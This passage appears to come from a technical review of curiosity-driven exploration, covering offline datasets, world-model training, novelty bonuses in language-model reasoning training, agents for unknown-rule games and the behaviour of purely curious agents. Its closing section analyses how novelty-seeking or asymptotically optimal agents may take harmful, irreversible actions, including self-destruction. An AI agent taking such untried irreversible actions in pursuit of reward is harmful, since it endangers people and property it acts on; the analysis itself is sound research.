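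One experiment on the walker compared data from a ProtoRL explorer with data from an agent that had been learning to stand. Policies were trained on each dataset for standing, walking, running and flipping. Those trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average. The comparison slightly favors exploration, because three of the four tasks were new to the agent that had learned to stand, and its data was only good for standing.

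When Yarats and colleagues replaced a quarter of the task-driven data with exploratory data, performance on new tasks was nearly as good as with exploratory data alone. Adding an intrinsic reward to the task reward during collection was less reliable. Data collected this way for standing was enough to learn walking, but data collected for running forward was not enough to learn running backward.

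The best offline learning algorithm also depended on the data. TD3, a standard algorithm with no protection against overvaluing untried actions, usually beat three algorithms designed to provide that protection. Yarats and colleagues suggest that this is because diverse data leaves fewer actions untried. Among the exploration methods, DIAYN did best with small datasets and the ICM with large ones. On the walker, training on random data also gave better results as the dataset grew, which suggests that walking is not a hard exploration problem.

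### Does curiosity collect better data for world models?

More recently, researchers have asked whether curiosity-driven exploration also produces better training data for large world models, which they usually train on recordings of people or of trained policies. Data collected through curiosity usually works better than data collected at random, but the evidence that it works better than data from people or experts is much weaker.

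The most direct comparison is in Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026). They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, then adapted it to ten new ones using 50 recorded episodes per task from each source. Their curious agent looked for places where the model's predicted image features changed a lot when decoded into an image and encoded again. A planner then used each adapted model to perform the new tasks. Video gain measures, in decibels, how much better the model's predictions are than repeating the last frame.

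| Data for adapting the model | Task score (0 to 1) | Video gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | −12.5 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 | 0.7 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 2.7 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 | 3.0 |
| Expert policies | 0.362 | 2.8 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 3.9 |
| All combined | 0.390 | 4.0 |

Curiosity closed most of the gap between random and expert data without using an expert, but it didn't beat people on either measure. The video test favours people and experts, since half of its clips came from people and half from experts. Each task was scored on three episodes, so the 0.04 gap between curiosity and the experts could be chance. Strangely, adapting the model to random data improved its video predictions but lowered its task score, so accurate-looking predictions are evidently not enough for planning.

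*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) also found that data from an agent that sought out situations where its world model was uncertain improved the model much more than random data alone. *WorldLLM* (2025), which used a language model as the world model, had mixed results. An agent whose reward used expert knowledge of the environment clearly beat random collection, but a similar agent without that knowledge did poorly. Some projects use both kinds of data. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) trains its world models on random play for broad coverage and on curious play for screens that random play rarely reaches.

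The least favourable result for curiosity comes from Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*. Models trained only on expert demonstrations tend to ignore the action and predict success whatever the robot does, because experts rarely do anything else. Bateman and colleagues propose collecting extra data with the reward

r_int = log q(a|s,s′) − log β(a|s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s)

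The sum of the first two terms is high when the result s′ reveals which action a the agent took and that action was unlikely given the existing data. If the action appears in 10% of cases in the data and the result identifies it with probability 0.8, the sum is log 8, or about 2.1. The last two terms raise the total for states that are more common in the target distribution ρ than in the existing data d.

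They tested this reward, AIM, in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They added 500 episodes to 3,000 demonstrations by a trained expert policy. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for how well the resulting models predicted the positions of the robot's tip and the block during three kinds of behaviour.

| Training data | Weak policy | Weak policy with odd contacts | Pushing the block away |
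|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 demonstrations | 0.203 | 0.378 | 0.147 |
| + 500 ICM episodes | 0.186 | 0.383 | 0.158 |
| + 500 DIAYN episodes | 0.186 | 0.388 | 0.143 |
| + 500 episodes with recovery from mistakes | 0.215 | 0.406 | 0.169 |
| + 500 AIM episodes | 0.344 | 0.411 | 0.165 |
| 300,000 demonstrations | 0.224 | 0.432 | 0.198 |

The ICM and DIAYN data gave little or no gain. Bateman and colleagues suggest that such explorers create "islands" of experience far from the demonstrations, which the model can't connect to what it has already learned. AIM works outward from the demonstrations. This may explain more of its success than the reward formula does, because removing either half of the formula barely changed the weak policy's score (0.340 or 0.344). AIM also had a large advantage only with the weak policy. In a simple grid world, random actions worked best when episodes could start anywhere,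 but did much worse from a fixed start.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on data from a real robot arm, using six hours each of human demonstrations, human play and autonomous robot play. The model trained on robot play had the lowest visual error in all six test categories, including missed grasps (0.066, against 0.080 for demonstrations and 0.071 for human play) and slips (0.078, against 0.090 and 0.088). But curiosity didn't drive the robot's play, since it had no novelty reward. A vision-language model looked at the scene and proposed tasks, which a trained policy attempted. The result supports training on varied data and shows that a robot can collect it without a person at the controls.

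### Collecting images for a robot's vision

Exploratory data can also train a vision model, as Zarifis and colleagues did with simulated robot arms. Their best agent sought both movements it predicted badly and images it reconstructed badly. It needed about 4 million steps to reach the error that an agent seeking only the images reached after 10 million. Random movement did worse than both, with a final error 26% higher than the image-seeking agent's.

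The best agent reduced final error by 14.5% in the main test and by 9.5% on a different robot arm. Its advantage also held when Zarifis and colleagues put objects in the scene and trained it and the image-seeking agent for another million steps. Its error was then only 5.6% lower over the whole image, but 24% lower on the robot and 17% lower on the objects. A likely reason is that it handled the objects more. In each round of data collection, it moved about 5.5 objects by more than 5 cm, compared with 4.6 for the image-seeking agent. Zarifis and colleagues leave testing these vision models on actual tasks to future work.

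### When covering everything is wasteful

The minimum number of episodes in Jin and colleagues' bound grows with S², the square of the number of states, so irrelevant detail greatly increases the exploration needed. A light switch that no task will involve doubles the number of states, which quadruples the minimum number of episodes for an agent that treats every combination as a separate state. Ten such switches multiply it by about a million. An agent with a good latent state could ignore the switches, but it would have to identify them as irrelevant before seeing any task.

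In ExORL's robot-arm reaching task, data from random actions gave better results than data from any exploration method. The exploration methods had moved the arm to positions outside the workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point and so nearer the targets. Hansen and Wang likewise point out that tasks involve a narrow part of what is possible in a world, which helps explain why expert data did so well in their planning test.

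Coverage can also be dangerous, as room D shows. Yin and colleagues let their robot play unsupervised for up to eight hours, but limited how far each joint could move. They also used the vision-language model to detect objects drifting out of reach and prompt the robot to bring them back.

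## Novelty rewards for language-model agents

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. On a hard question, the model gets no reward until it happens to answer correctly, so exploration is difficult, as it is in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2025 and 2026, several groups added novelty bonuses to this kind of training.

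### How training on correct answers narrows a model

The language model is the policy, and each action adds one token, a word or part of a word. For every question, the model writes a group of answers. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then calculates an advantage for each answer:

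A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

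Researchers measure the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 30% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its pass@1 averages 20% and its pass@32 averages 98%. If training raises the model's accuracy to 100% on the first question and lowers it to zero on the second, both averages become 50%. The model is now right more often on a single try, but it will never solve the second question.

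In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) saw this narrowing on the training questions themselves. For two models, they compared the answers each wrote during training with the same number of answers from its base model, the version before this training. The models in training solved questions faster at first, but the base models eventually solved more.

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers became less varied even on questions it had not yet solved. Those questions gave it no signal to learn from, so the effect of concentrating on one answer to the solved questions had evidently carried over to them.

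### Definitions of novelty for text

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists "What counts as novelty for a language model?" as an open question. When a model writes an answer, the next state is the text so far plus the token it chose, so a forward model would have nothing to learn and its prediction error would always be zero. Counting how often each text has appeared also fails, because almost every long answer is new, even if it only rewords an old one.

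Grouping similar texts can also fail. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. It then gave each embedding a hash code, as in SimHash, and counted how often each code appeared. Most answers received the same or neighbouring codes, so the counts hardly distinguished them.

Dai and colleagues instead reward answers that the model itself found unlikely:

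B = −(1/T)·Σ log π(o_t | q, o_1, …, o_{t−1})

Here q is the question, o_t is the t-th of the answer's T tokens, and π is the probability the model gave that token. B is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. It is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave every token 0.5.

A model could increase B by writing nonsense, so they limit the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward r:

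r_total = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

With κ = 2, α = ω = 1, and rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, a right answer earns 1.11 if B is 0.11 and 1.5 if B is 0.69. A wrong answer earns −0.89 and −0.5, respectively. The total reward is therefore highest for unexpected right answers and lowest for confident mistakes.

The second bonus is the standard deviation of K estimates of the reward an unfinished answer will get. Each estimator is trained on a different sample of past answers. The bonus measures ensemble disagreement about the reward instead of about the next observation.

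Song and colleagues count only the final results. The models they studied gave fewer than 50 different results per question on average, even over many attempts, so counting is practical. If N(q, a) is the number of times the model has given result a to question q, the bonus is

b = min(1, 1/√N(q, a)) − b_0

Without the constant b_0, the model would keep earning a bonus for results the checker has already marked wrong. With b_0 = 0.5, a result earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a negative one after that. Song and colleagues exclude the final result's tokens from the update so the model can't learn to attach strange numbers to its usual reasoning.

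This bonus measures lifelong novelty. They also tested an equivalent of episodic novelty by penalizing each answer by the number of other answers in its group with the same result, divided by the group size. If five of eight answers give the result 12, each of the five loses 4/8 = 0.5.

They also analysed a simplified problem with K lines of reasoning that lead to only m results. If learning about one line of reasoning carries over to all others with the same result, an algorithm like UCB1 has a regret of at most about √(mT·log T) over T attempts, regardless of K. Without that generalization, the regret can grow with K, even when m is small.

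In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) measure an answer's novelty using the model's own activations. They average the last-layer activations over the whole answer to get a feature vector h, then compute E3B's elliptical bonus, hᵀC⁻¹h. They build C from the answers in the current group instead of from an episode's observations. *ExTra* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the cosine distance between the embeddings u and v of two answers, 1 − u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖).

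Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, apply random network distillation to the complete text of the question and answer. Their method, i-MENTOR (renamed IMAGINE in the paper's 2026 version), uses two very small networks separate from the language model. Only wrong answers earn the bonus, which the method adds after calculating the advantages:

A_new = A_old + ‖f̂(q, o) − f(q, o)‖²/(running standard deviation of this error)

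In the example with two right answers, a wrong answer becomes more likely if its bonus is above 0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns from the bonus alone.

### One answer or the best of many

The table shows the percentage of questions solved by models trained without and with each bonus. The figures for the two bonuses based on final results are averages over two models and two training sets, measured at the end of training.

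| Bonus | Test | One answer | Best of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | AIME 2024 | 21 → 23 | 41.9 → 48.5 (of 16) |
| Disagreement among 16 value estimates | AIME 2024 | 17.8 → 20.5 | 36.0 → 41.9 (of 16) |
| Random network distillation | AIME 2024 | 30.0 → 36.7 | 33.3 → 40.0 (of 32) |
| Result counts over training | four maths tests | 29.8 → 32.0 | 48.3 → 49.4 (of 32) |
| Penalty for repeats in a group | four maths tests | 29.8 → 31.5 | 48.3 → 51.0 (of 32) |
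| Distance between hidden states | AIME 2024 | slight loss | 80 answers do as well as 256 |

AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The 22% gain that Gao and colleagues report for a single answer is relative and amounts to two more questions solved. Their results with Qwen2.5-3B on other tasks are stronger evidence because they average five runs. The bonus raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.5% on school-level word problems, and from 38.7% to 47.4% on Countdown-4, where the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target.

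Gao and colleagues' bonus seems to have improved the model's answers without making them more varied. On AIME, the trained model solved no more questions with eight attempts than with one.

When Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, the perplexity bonus raised average single-answer accuracy across four tests from 48.2% to 50.6%, but only if they removed it partway through training. Keeping the bonus at full strength throughout left the average at 48.2%. This fits the concern that a model can always find another unlikely way to write an answer. The bonus based on value estimates shrank by itself during training, much as a count-based bonus would.

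In Song and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the gain in pass@32, the share of problems solved by at least one of 32 answers, depended on when training stopped. At each method's best checkpoint, pass@32 averaged 55.0% without a bonus, 55.0% with a bonus based on result counts and 54.9% with a penalty for repeats. It then fell for all three, but least with the penalty. The bonuses therefore seem to slow the loss of variety, and stopping earlier would have preserved more of it. Single-answer accuracy improved even at the best checkpoint, where result counts raised it from 30.9% to 32.5%.

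Tuyls and colleagues' bonus is the only one that clearly improves the best of many answers while making single answers somewhat worse. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO, the trained model did worse than the base model if each could give many answers. With their bonus, it no longer did worse. The resulting answers were also less probable under the base model, which suggests that training did more than reinforce the model's existing habits.

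They also used the same measure without any training, to pick a small, varied set of answers from thousands to send to the checker. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this improved checking efficiency by more than 50% on four of five tasks. With the weakest model, it either didn't help or made results worse. It also failed when they made the sampling more random, probably because incoherent answers look novel, which is a text version of the noisy-TV problem where the model itself produces the noise.

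The studies disagree about whether to give a bonus when every answer to a question is wrong. Gao and colleagues designed their bonus partly for this case, while Tuyls and colleagues withhold theirs because including it hurt performance. One likely reason is that Tuyls and colleagues add the bonus before GRPO normalizes the rewards. When all the answers are wrong, the rewards differ only in their bonuses, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Gao and colleagues avoid this by adding the bonus after normalization.

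The models in these training experiments had 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The results may not apply to frontier models, and they are not evidence about whether developers train those models with novelty rewards.

### Choosing goals by predicted progress

Learning progress can also guide which tasks an agent practises. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent uses learning progress to choose from a large set of goals written in ordinary language. It earns a reward only for achieving the goal it is working on.

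The agent can't afford to test itself on every goal at regular intervals. Tracking only the goals it has practised is cheap, but misses improvements that carry over to similar goals. MAGELLAN therefore trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success, C(g), on any goal g. Success at growing carrots might then raise the prediction for growing potatoes. The estimated progress is

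LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.6 for one goal and falls from 0.9 to 0.7 for another, their scores are 0.4 and 0.2, so the agent picks the first twice as often. A goal it always achieves or always fails gets a score near zero. The agent also picks some goals at random, and the share picked this way falls from 100% to 20% during training.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world they designed. With MAGELLAN, the agent mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed unless experts had sorted the goals into groups. When new goals appeared during training, only the MAGELLAN agent mastered them all. Keeping the predictor's language model frozen gave poor results, so general knowledge of language was not enough to predict progress. Little-Zoo's goals are related by design, so MAGELLAN's advantage may be smaller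 where practice on one goal helps less with others.

### Games with unknown rules

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability with small video games. The agent sees the screen and knows which actions are available, but not what they do or how to win. Later levels can introduce new objects and rules. The score depends on how efficiently the agent uses its actions compared with people.

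*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that people can solve all the benchmark's games, while the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released. Systems built around a model have since done much better. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) gives the highest score on the benchmark's community leaderboard in late July 2026 as 85.1%, reported for NVIDIA's NOOA system running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That score is for a complete system, so it doesn't show whether or how much novelty rewards contributed.

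Courtis and colleagues' own agent, OPINE-World, has an explicit method of exploring such games. The agent uses a language model to write its world model as a Python program. It works in a loop:

1. The agent converts each screen into a list of objects and records what every action did to them.
2. It checks whether the program reproduces everything recorded so far. If not, the language model rewrites the program using the failed predictions.
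3. Once the program fits the record, the agent searches it for a plan that should win. If the plan fails in the real game, the failure exposes an error in the program.
4. If it finds no winning plan, it experiments with actions whose effects are still uncertain.

The agent also keeps notes in ordinary language, for guesses too vague to program. To choose experiments, it groups its observations by type of object, action and circumstances. A group with n observations, c of which had the most common outcome, gets the priority

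1 − c/(1 + n)

The games are deterministic, so mixed outcomes mean the program is missing something. If a button opens a door only half the time, the agent looks for a difference between the successes and the failures, such as the colour of a nearby tile.

In a random world, this reasoning would lead the agent into the noisy-TV problem. In the four-room example, the formula gives rooms A and C a priority of 0.003 after 300 visits, while room B stays at about 0.5, so the agent would keep looking there for a rule that doesn't exist. The formula also doesn't protect the agent from the pit in room D, because an untried door gets a priority of 1.

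With Claude Opus 4.8 as its language model, the agent completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4%, compared with 1.5% for the model alone. Removing the part that tracks uncertain effects lowered the score by 20.2 points, so directed exploration helped, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the system. Courtis and colleagues reported the 78.4% themselves for public games, while the ARC Prize Foundation's 0.50% comes from a semi-private set, so the two are not directly comparable.

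## What agents trained only on curiosity do

The language-model studies added novelty bonuses to a reward for correct answers. Removing the task reward shows what a novelty reward favours by itself. In their 2018 study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues trained agents whose only reward was a forward model's prediction error. According to OpenAI, the agents' behaviour ranged from seemingly random actions to deliberate interaction with the environment.

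### Why the agents avoided dying

Burda and colleagues withheld the end-of-episode signal so that their agents would not learn to survive just to collect more reward. When rewards are negative, an agent that receives the signal learns to end the episode as quickly as possible.

The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues' explanation is that death sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. Suppose the novelty ahead of the agent is worth V, and after dying it needs k dull steps to get back to the same place. Dying then costs

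V − γ^k·V = (1 − γ^k)·V

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that dies loses 95% of its expected future reward V if it needs 300 steps to get back to where it died, but only 18% if it needs 20. If the agent received an end-of-episode signal, it would lose all of V in both cases.

This is a weaker motive than self-preservation. In the paper's words, death is "to be avoided only if it is boring". V shrinks as the game becomes familiar, so an agent with little left to discover loses little by dying. The formula also omits any curiosity reward for the death itself, which may be hard to predict the first few times.

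### Games played without a score

The table lists what the curious agents did in several games, with the explanations that Burda and colleagues or OpenAI give.

| Game | Behaviour | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | Hit bricks and kept the ball in play | Hits make the pattern of bricks more complicated, while losing restores the familiar full wall |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses | The details of a new area are impossible to predict |
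| *Bowling* | Outscored agents trained on a clipped version of the score | The scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike |
| *Pong* against the computer | Prolonged the game instead of winning it | The agent maximizes bounces, not points |
| *Atlantis*, *Ice Hockey* | Could do worse than random play | The score has little to do with what the agent explores, or it explores inefficiently |

The *Bowling* result is less impressive than it sounds. Clipping usually caps each reward at 1, so the agents trained on the score may have earned no more for a strike than for a single pin. The result also shows that an agent without a score reward can still respond to the score. OpenAI points out that a score change is rewarding if the screen displays it and the agent can't easily predict it.

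*Pong* separates novelty from success more clearly. Winning a point ends the rally and leads to another serve, which the agent has seen many times, whereas a long rally keeps producing new positions. When Burda and colleagues had curiosity-driven agents control both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator broke, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the agents' actions. The two players shared part of one network and neither was rewarded for winning, so this was closer to cooperation than to a contest.

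### Play with dangerous objects

Burda and colleagues noticed that agents trained with random network distillation (RND) often kept interacting with dangerous objects after collecting all the points they could reliably get. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in *Pitfall!* did similar things.

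The researchers tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. This fits their record of the bonus during one episode, where the labelled spikes include eight narrow escapes from an enemy and four lost lives. An agent drawn to danger can still avoid death, since a jump over the skull is an unusual sight, while touching the skull eventually leads back to the familiar start.

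Rarity is a better explanation for why the habit starts than for why it persists, because each jump makes the scene more familiar. The habit may persist partly because RND divides the bonus by a running measure of the returns from that bonus, so when all bonuses shrink together, the largest can still be worth pursuing.

These agents also had a score reward, so they are not examples of curiosity alone. The score reward helped lead them to the places where they played, and it discouraged dying while there were still points to collect, because score returns stopped at the end of a game. Once an agent expected no more points, dying no longer reduced its expected score, and the novelty bonus determined what it did next. The behaviour is therefore good evidence of what the bonus favours when the agent expects no more points, but it doesn't show that the agent would give up points for danger.

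### Robots and objects

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put a simulated agent in a bare room, 10 metres square, with one or two objects such as cones and cylinders. The agent was a sphere with a camera. It could move, turn, and apply forces to any object in view within two metres. In the main version, the agent's world model learned to work out which action had produced a series of images. Another network predicted the world model's errors, and the agent favoured actions with a high predicted error. It had no other reward.

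At first the agent mostly moved around, and the world model's error fell as the model learned the effects of this movement. Then the error rose because the agent had turned to the objects, which are harder to predict. It had an object in view and within reach in about 60% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. When there were two objects, an agent that predicted its errors 40 steps ahead gathered both around itself, but one that predicted them only five steps ahead did not.

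Haber and colleagues explain these stages as boredom with what the agent has mastered, but part of the attraction may be a form of the noisy-TV problem. If the agent presses an object into the floor, the object stays still however hard the push, so the images don't show how much force the agent used. The world model keeps making errors, so the agent keeps earning reward. Haber and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it is unclear whether an alternative world model they tried fully solved it. The agent still learned from its play. On new examples with an object in reach, its world model identified the force correctly 51% of the time, compared with 42% after random actions.

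Zarifis and colleagues gave simulated robot arms an added reward for prediction error above the level expected for the situation and action. This made the robot push objects further. The largest movement of any object in a run averaged 17.9 cm, up from 12.2 cm. Rewarding all prediction error encouraged large, jerky movements in the example runs they inspected. They attribute this to bigger movements changing the image more, which tends to produce bigger errors. Rewarding only the error above the expected level made the movements smoother.

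*PlayPolicy* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from human play, argues that novelty rewards do not steer a robot towards the safe, object-centred contact that skilled handling requires. The experiments above support only the claim about safety. Curious agents often seek out objects, but a reward for prediction error does not encourage them to be gentle.

### Behaviours that emerge and vanish

A curious agent's reward changes as its model learns, so its behaviour keeps changing. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm with two cubes and a simulated humanoid for 100,000 episodes each, with prediction error as the only reward. The table describes one run of each.

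| Episodes (approximate) | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | pushes both cubes around | has learned to balance |
| 15,000–30,000 | lifts the red cube, at first with the help of the bin's sloping walls | stumbles forwards and backwards, then swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | carries cubes over long distances | stands on one leg, catches itself when falling and sits down |
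| 55,000 | – | returns to walking, now with quick turns |
| 70,000 | balances cubes on their edges and corners | stands on one leg again, with knee bends and stretches |
| 80,000 | moves both cubes at once | – |

Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting the red cube made it more rewarding because the model could then mispredict its height as well. They identified most of these behaviours by watching the robots, so descriptions such as "balances cubes" may make the behaviour sound more purposeful than it was.

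Curiosity only partly explains the humanoid's balance. The simulator ended the episode early if the robot tilted more than 15 degrees, and the reward for each step was between 0 and 1, so a robot that fell after 20 steps could earn at most 20, compared with 200 for staying up for the full 200 steps. Burda and colleagues had removed this survival incentive from their experiments.

Useful behaviours disappeared because the network overwrote them as it pursued new rewards. Groth and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They trained a new policy to lift the red cube, with five randomly chosen copies available as fixed skills. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 sped up learning about as much as a set of hand-designed helper rewards. It remained an open question how a robot could tell which of its short-lived behaviours are worth keeping.

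### Does curiosity agree with human goals?

Burda and colleagues conclude that in environments designed by people, extrinsic reward may often align with seeking novelty. They suggest this is because game designers guide players by arranging what they encounter. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a player who does well sees a new level, while one who does badly sees the first screen again. The explanation is plausible, and it fits *Pong*, where winning brings little that is new. But the researchers did not test it, for example by changing a game so that failure led somewhere new.

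Curious agents beat random play in 70–75% of Atari games, but this result depends on which goals and worlds people have chosen. If a game's scoring were reversed, so that every point gained became a point lost, an agent that had beaten random play would do worse than random play. Across any set of goals that includes the opposite of each, a curious agent therefore beats random play on exactly half, ignoring ties.

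In the four-room example, the agent's score also depends on where the designer puts the points. An agent rewarded for prediction error settles in room B because the noise there never becomes predictable. If each visit to room B earns a point, the agent scores well. If the points are in room A instead, it scores almost nothing, less than an agent that chooses doors at random and visits room A about once before falling into the pit.

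The robot experiments are biased in a similar way, because all three designs made it easier for the agent to take an interest in the things people cared about. Haber and colleagues put their agent in a bare room, where it had little to investigate except the objects and its own motion. In Groth and colleagues' experiment, 48 of the 72 numbers that the arm's model predicted described the two cubes. Pathak and colleagues trained a real robot arm on ensemble disagreement, and it learned to touch unfamiliar objects, but it processed images with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had labelled.

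A more recent study, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), tied novelty directly to goals. A simulated robot learned to follow commands made up of a verb, a colour and a shape, using both a task reward and a curiosity reward. After 60,000 rounds of training, it carried out 85% of commands it had not trained on, compared with 41% without curiosity. The robot without curiosity reached 81% after twice as much training. Whenever the robot achieved any goal on the list, even the wrong one, a tutor's voice named it, and the full curiosity reward included surprise at that voice. This gave the robot an extra reason to try things that its designers counted as goals.

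*Is this machine playing?* (2026) objects more broadly that curiosity methods still use an engineered signal to define what counts as progress. It instead examines what an already capable agent does without a reward, checker or curriculum to specify which activities are worth pursuing.

An unbiased test would begin with environments that weren't built to entertain or teach, such as a simulated warehouse or office network. Before training began, people who had never seen the agent act would write down goals for each environment, including things the agent should leave undisturbed. A simpler version could use existing games but put the new scenery behind doors that don't lead toward winning, while keeping the rules and the way to win the same. In both versions, researchers would withhold the end-of-episode signal, hide any score on the screen, and restart failed agents in varied places instead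 of a familiar one.

Random play is too weak a comparison for such a test. Researchers should also train one agent that is rewarded only for surviving and another that is rewarded only for moving things. If these do as well as the curious agent, survival or activity is enough to explain its success. If curiosity helped with 60% of goals, the test would need about 200 independent goals to distinguish this reliably from an even split. Researchers should also report how badly the agent did on the remaining goals, since a good average could hide serious harm to its performance on a few.

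## What rewarding novelty implies for autonomous agents

A robot in a house, or a program with access to real accounts, often can't start again after a fatal mistake as an agent exploring a game can. In these settings, the safety of a novelty reward depends largely on how the agent treats untried actions that it could not undo.

### The irreversibility argument

The main worry about novelty rewards is an argument with three premises:

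1. The reward is highest for what the agent has not yet tried.
2. Some of the actions it has not tried are harmful and irreversible.
3. The agent cannot find out which ones without trying them.

If all three hold, an agent rewarded only for novelty will eventually do something harmful that it cannot undo.

Room D in the four-room example closely fits this argument. Agents that count visits or seek disagreement between models soon fall into the pit. But premise 1 doesn't hold for prediction error or learning progress, which give no reward until the agent has seen an outcome. This protects the agent partly because the example is simple and the agent values each door separately. A neural network generalizes, so if unfamiliar doors have usually led to high rewards, it will probably assign a high value to the next one too.

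Premise 3 is the weakest. People don't have to jump off a cliff to learn that it is dangerous, because they have seen other things fall. The four-room example contains no such evidence, so it shows what happens when premise 3 is true, but not how often it is true.

Even an agent that knows the risk of exploring may take it. Suppose opening a new door gives a bonus of 1, familiar rooms give nothing, and the agent correctly estimates a 1% chance of a pit behind each new door. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of at most 1 per step, its future bonuses are worth at most 99, so the expected loss from opening the door is at most 0.99. This is less than the bonus, so the agent opens the door. After 100 such doors, the chance that it has avoided every pit is only 37%. With γ = 0.999, future bonuses could be worth up to 999, and an agent that expected plenty of safe novelty elsewhere would leave the door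 shut.

### Agents that have to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result about agents that seek ordinary rewards. The agent cannot restart, and it receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

Let V^π be the return the agent can expect from now on, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. Let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same position. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

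V* − V^π → 0

with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap, averaged over time, goes to zero. These are modest demands, because they ignore everything the agent has already lost. As with the guarantees for counting, an agent at the bottom of a pit meets them.

The theorem also requires Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment leads towards maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for being unable to destroy itself.

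The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose there is a lever it could pull every day, but it only ever pulls it five times. A second world could be identical except that the sixth pull brings maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same way and never pulls the lever a sixth time. In the second world, V* is 1 whenever the agent could make that pull, while V^π stays below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

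The same reasoning applies to any number of pulls and to any computable sequence of actions. If each attempt at a sequence has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, that limit is about 37% for 1,000 attempts and 0.005% for 10,000.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying was unlikely.

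The theorem sets no time limit, so the destruction could be very far off. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, and a robot in a padded room might do equally well by its own measure. They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every means of self-destruction would mean losing a huge amount of ability.

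The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, considers every computable environment and maximizes expected reward, and it may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. The paper gives a simplified example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. With a prior probability of one half, a second action gives 0 forever; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start and continuing only if it gives a reward of 1 has an expected value of 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops, and it may miss a better reward forever.

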